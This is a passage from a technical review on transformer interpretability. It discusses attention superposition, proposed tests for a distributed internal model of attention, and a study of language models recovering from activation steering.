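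He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced the 12 heads in each layer of a small Pythia model with about 6,000 simpler ones. Each simple head writes in only one direction, and no more than 64 are active at any token. About a quarter of the simple heads corresponded to several original heads. For example, one that continues repeated phrases containing "you" was split almost equally between two induction heads. Some simple heads still perform copy suppression or attend to a sink. The researchers don't know why some functions, such as induction, stay mostly in single heads while others are spread over several.

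Other studies give more limited support. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that several heads in the same layer compute together, which is active in questions beginning with "Which". *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports heads whose attention patterns are the same on average but quite different on a given sequence, and whose combined effect isn't the sum of their separate effects. By contrast, *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) notes that the researchers who proposed attention superposition later decided that their first toy example didn't quite show it. The paper looked for superposition in how models recall facts, and found that the models relied too little on one of the steps superposition would require.

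If attention superposition is common, a model of attention may not describe individual heads. A state that indicated "looking up 'keep … on track'" would be accurate about heads A and B together, but wouldn't match the usual behaviour of either. A researcher who compared the state with each head's attention pattern separately might wrongly reject it as a model of attention.

### A record that builds up by addition

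Attention superposition is a way of attending, and a network could attend this way without modeling its attention. But heads can also combine their outputs into something that resembles a record. He and colleagues give an example from arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "36+62=", three of their simple heads bring information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three, so together the heads identify the number.

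A summary of attention could form in a similar way. Suppose the tokens in a quoted passage carry a feature for "quotation", and several heads copy this feature when they attend to the passage. The amount of it that reaches the current position is

r = Σₕ cₕ Σⱼ aₕⱼ

where aₕⱼ is the weight that head h gives to token j of the passage, and cₕ is how strongly the head copies the feature. If five heads give the passage weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, and every cₕ is 1, then r is 3.0. This single number measures how much the heads attended to the passage. Later heads could use it to attend there less, and Merullo and colleagues have shown that one to three directions can be enough to steer a head.

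Removing the first of the five heads would lower r only from 3.0 to 2.1. Later attention might barely change, so an experimenter who removed one head at a time could conclude that none of them mattered.

Something like r probably exists in many transformers, since it requires only heads that copy a shared feature, but for the same reason it is weak evidence of a model of attention. A high value of r could mean that earlier heads attended to the quotation, or only that the current word is related to a quotation. To tell which, an experimenter could have a feed-forward network write the feature when no head had attended to the quotation. If later heads avoided the quotation anyway and the model's predictions got worse, r would have caused the kind of error that the error criterion requires. If avoiding the quotation was still the right response to the text, r would be about the text rather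 than about attention.

### When "distributed" explains too much

Almost no negative result can rule out the claim that a model of attention is distributed. If no single head or small group of heads contains the model, a larger group may, or the model may be in a form that a linear readout can't recover. A large enough search will always succeed, because the residual stream contains the information used to compute the attention scores.

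To make the claim testable, researchers have to limit this freedom in advance by specifying the layers, the number of directions and the feature of attention that the directions represent. They might claim, for example, that eight directions after layer 20 indicate which paragraph the earlier heads mostly attended to. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so eight directions would be about 0.2% of them. Finding the same information in 2,000 dimensions would be much less surprising.

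The researcher should then find the eight directions on one set of texts and test them on another. The claim also implies that removing one contributing head should have a small effect, removing the whole group should have a large one, and removing equally active heads from outside the group should have little effect. If removing the group has no more effect than removing the other heads, the claim is false, though some other distributed model might exist.

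A group of heads can meet the five criteria as well as a single head can, but only with a state that someone has specified.

### Probing for past and upcoming attention

The first test is to train a probe, usually a linear readout, to predict from the residual stream where heads have attended or are about to attend. The probe needs to be compared with a baseline that receives only the tokens and their positions, because the words alone are often enough to predict where heads will attend.

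Suppose a text has four paragraphs, and the probe predicts which one the heads in the next five layers will attend to most. If the baseline is right 70% of the time and the probe 74%, the stream adds little information. The researcher could use texts whose four paragraphs contain the same sentence. If the baseline falls to 30% and the probe is still right 60% of the time, differences in wording can't explain the gap. Piefke and colleagues used a similar comparison when they decoded the spotlight's position.

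Some probes would succeed for uninteresting reasons. For instance, a probe should easily predict whether a head is about to put most of its attention on an attention sink. Because the sink's key is almost constant, its score is almost a linear function of the vector the head uses to compute its query. A probe that predicts this score may only be repeating part of the head's own calculation.

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, show both the promise and the risks of reading out hidden states. They train a small adapter that rescales a vector from inside a language model and adds a learned vector to it. They then insert the result into a prompt that asks the same model what the inserted vector means. When Llama 3.1 8B completes "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens", the descriptions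 it gives with the adapter can mention Plato, although neither the original prompt nor the answer does.

In a test on 500 questions of this kind, the trained adapter found the missing link in 91.0% of them, compared with 85.6% for linear probes and 56.4% for the untrained method. But the adapter had ten attempts at every layer and token, and on questions where both the trained and untrained methods succeeded, only 4.26% of its descriptions named the link. Anyone running a similar search for a model of attention would need to measure how often that many attempts succeed by chance.

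The learned vector alone also accounted for about 85% of the improvement during training, and it produced generic descriptions when the input was blank. So even a fluent statement such as "attending to the second paragraph" could come mostly from the readout. Pepper and colleagues decoded what hidden states were about, such as Plato, but not where heads attended. A researcher could train a similar adapter on descriptions of attention patterns, with blank inputs and repeated paragraphs as controls.

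### Swapping the state between prompts

Only an intervention can show that later heads use the information. A researcher can run the model on two prompts that differ only in an opening instruction of the same length, which could lead heads to attend to paragraph A in the first run and paragraph B in the second. The researcher then copies the candidate state from the first run into the second. If later heads avoid whatever earlier heads have covered, they should now avoid A and return to B.

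The size of the candidate state also matters, because copying the whole residual stream at every position would make later heads behave exactly as they did in the first run, whatever the stream represented. A fair comparison would also swap random sets containing the same number of directions, and directions that carry the topic of each paragraph. If those swaps redirected later heads just as well, the candidate state would have no special role.

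Merullo and colleagues came close to this test when they swapped the contents of the narrow channels in GPT-2 Small between sentences. But they didn't vary where earlier heads attended while holding fixed the signals about which name to avoid. Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" in the text, which shows what the head responds to but doesn't test for a model of attention.

### Separating where heads look from what they write

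The most decisive test would change a head's attention pattern without changing its output, then change the output without changing the pattern, and see which change affects later heads. In an ordinary transformer, only the output leaves the head, so changing the pattern inside the head while keeping the output the same can't affect anything later. To make the first half of the test informative, the researcher has to change the pattern through the earlier signals that determine where the head attends.

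Take the text "The dog by the gate barked. The dog by the barn slept." Suppose a group of earlier heads attends to the first "dog", and a later head then attends to "gate". The value vectors for the two dogs contain the same content but different positions. A researcher could make three changes:

1. Edit the signals that direct the earlier heads, so that they attend to the second "dog", but restore their original outputs.
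2. Leave those signals alone and change the scores inside the earlier heads, so that they attend to the second "dog", and let their outputs change.
3. Keep the attention patterns and change the content of the outputs from "dog" to "cat".

The later head should respond differently depending on what it uses:

| Change | It uses a forecast of attention | It uses a record of attention | It uses only the content |
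|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Signals edited, outputs restored | Shifts to "barn" | No shift | No shift |
| 2. Scores changed inside the heads | No shift | Shifts to "barn" | No shift |
| 3. Content changed | No shift | No shift | Shifts elsewhere |

The forecast in this table forms before the earlier heads run, so it can't reflect a change inside them. After the second change, it would still indicate the first "dog" while the heads attended to the second. If the later head stayed on "gate", it would be following a false forecast. A record forms from the earlier heads' outputs, so it would reflect the second change. A state that described only the text would not, because the text is the same as before.

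Neither result would be conclusive. After the first change, the later head might shift because it reads the same signals as the earlier heads, without any forecast of what they will do. After the second, it might shift because the earlier heads fetched the position of "dog" along with the word, as the duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 Small appear to do. A state that tracked where many heads had attended, regardless of what they fetched, would be better evidence of a record. The evidence would be stronger still if editing only that state redirected the later head.

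The researcher would have to change whole groups of heads. If only one head were changed, the rest of its group might continue the old behaviour because of attention superposition, and self-repair could hide the effect of the change. Random changes of the same size would show how much of any shift came from disruption alone.

Existing experiments cover parts of this test. Elhage and colleagues froze attention patterns in small models. McDougall and colleagues changed the name movers' outputs, which is something like the third change in the table. They did not make the complementary change, in which the name movers attend elsewhere but write something with the same content.

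### Recovery from activation steering

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, ICML 2026), which Graziano co-authored, reports something like self-monitoring across many features of a large model. While models answered simple questions, the researchers added the direction of an unrelated feature to the residual stream at every token, a technique called activation steering. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability and steered it towards body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability, although the steering was still on.

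The researchers tested five models on 38 questions. They set the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100. Another language model scored the answers and looked for phrases that marked a new attempt. Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 responses, and its final attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of all responses. The four smaller models each improved on their first attempt in less than 1% of responses. None of the models started again in 7,892 trials without steering.

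To find features involved in these restarts, McKenzie and colleagues paired each answer with the wrong question and identified 26 features whose activity differed between matched and mismatched pairs. When they suppressed all 26 in Llama-3.3-70B, restarts fell from 7.4% to 5.5% and successful recoveries fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. Suppressing random features with similar activity had no such effect.

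Only about half of the 26 features were clearly more active when the answer was off topic, so the set isn't a clean off-topic detector. The researchers repeated the test on 20 new questions, suppressing the features that were more active off topic and the remaining ones separately, and each group seemed to matter. This could point to a distributed mechanism, but the samples were small. On these questions, suppressing all 26 features reduced successful recoveries from about 12 in 239 responses to about 9 in 238, which could easily be chance.

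### Does the model monitor itself or read its own text?

A restart need not involve any information about the model's internal state. By the time the model writes "wait", its off-topic text is already part of the input, and it can respond to that text as it would to a mistake in anyone's writing. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by giving the model the beginning of an off-topic answer that steering had produced, then letting it continue without steering:

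| Condition | Responses with a restart | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic beginning supplied, steering off | 7.0–13.5% | About 95% |
| Steering on throughout, same questions | 2–3% | About 50% |

The off-topic text was enough to cause restarts, and the model restarted more often when nothing was interfering with it. If restarts depended mainly on detecting the interference itself, the difference should have gone the other way. However, steering might also make it harder for the model to act on whatever it detects. (The rate with steering is lower than the overall 7.4% because this comparison used only questions that had produced long off-topic answers.)

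A second control tested whether the text after a restart stays on topic simply because on-topic text leads to more on-topic text. If so, supplying an on-topic beginning should protect the model from steering as well as its own restart does. The researchers compared 447 recoveries with steered continuations of on-topic beginnings of matching length. Continuations averaged 8.7 out of 100 with no supplied beginning and 30.4 with an on-topic one, while the text after the model's own restarts averaged 54.5.

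According to the conference summary of *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, the restart is often a response to the model's own off-topic text, but text continuation can't fully explain why the model then stays on topic. Part of the remaining difference may come from selection. A recovery counts only if a later attempt scores higher than the first, so the 54.5 excludes failed restarts, while the supplied beginnings were not filtered this way. The model's own text also includes an explicit statement that it went wrong, which may work like an instruction to stay on topic. Adding such an instruction to the question raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%.

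In a further experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on example answers that go off topic and then return. Training on more of these examples made the model restart more often under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same.

### The dispute over attentional self-monitoring

Normandale and colleagues write that the largest models have developed the ability to monitor and adjust their attention during tasks, and can shift it "under internal noise". For the first claim they cite Pepper and colleagues, whose main experiments decode the meaning of hidden states and don't test whether a model monitors or adjusts its attention. The steering study fits the claim much better than the Pepper paper does. Those two papers share most of their authors, so Normandale and colleagues may have had the steering study in mind.

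McKenzie and colleagues, who ran the steering study, have become more cautious. In a version from February 2026, they called the effect of the 26 features causal evidence for "dedicated internal consistency-checking circuits". *Introducing the AE Alignment Podcast*, a post about the work from AE Studio, where most of the researchers are based, repeats that claim. In the later version, the researchers conclude that the features contribute to explicit self-correction, but they do not go as far as calling them a clearly identified circuit for detecting off-topic text.

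Whether the study concerns attention depends on how attention is defined. Normandale and colleagues draw on philosophers who describe it as a changing set of priorities that organises thought over time. On that view, returning from body positions to probability is a shift of attention. Such a shift is also closer to the system-wide competition Graziano describes than a single head's weights are. But the study measured the topic of the text, not the competition inside the network that produced it. A model could return to the question by changing where its heads attend, or by changing what its feed-forward networks write while the heads attend as before.

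McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether models also recover from direct edits to attention heads. Researchers could test whether the 26 features they found are linked to attention by redirecting groups of heads, keeping the text so far unchanged, and recording how the features respond before the model writes its next token. If the features tracked where the heads attended, and suppressing the features made the heads slower to return to the question, the features would be a serious candidate for a distributed model of attention. If they became active only after off-topic words appeared, they would be responding to the text.
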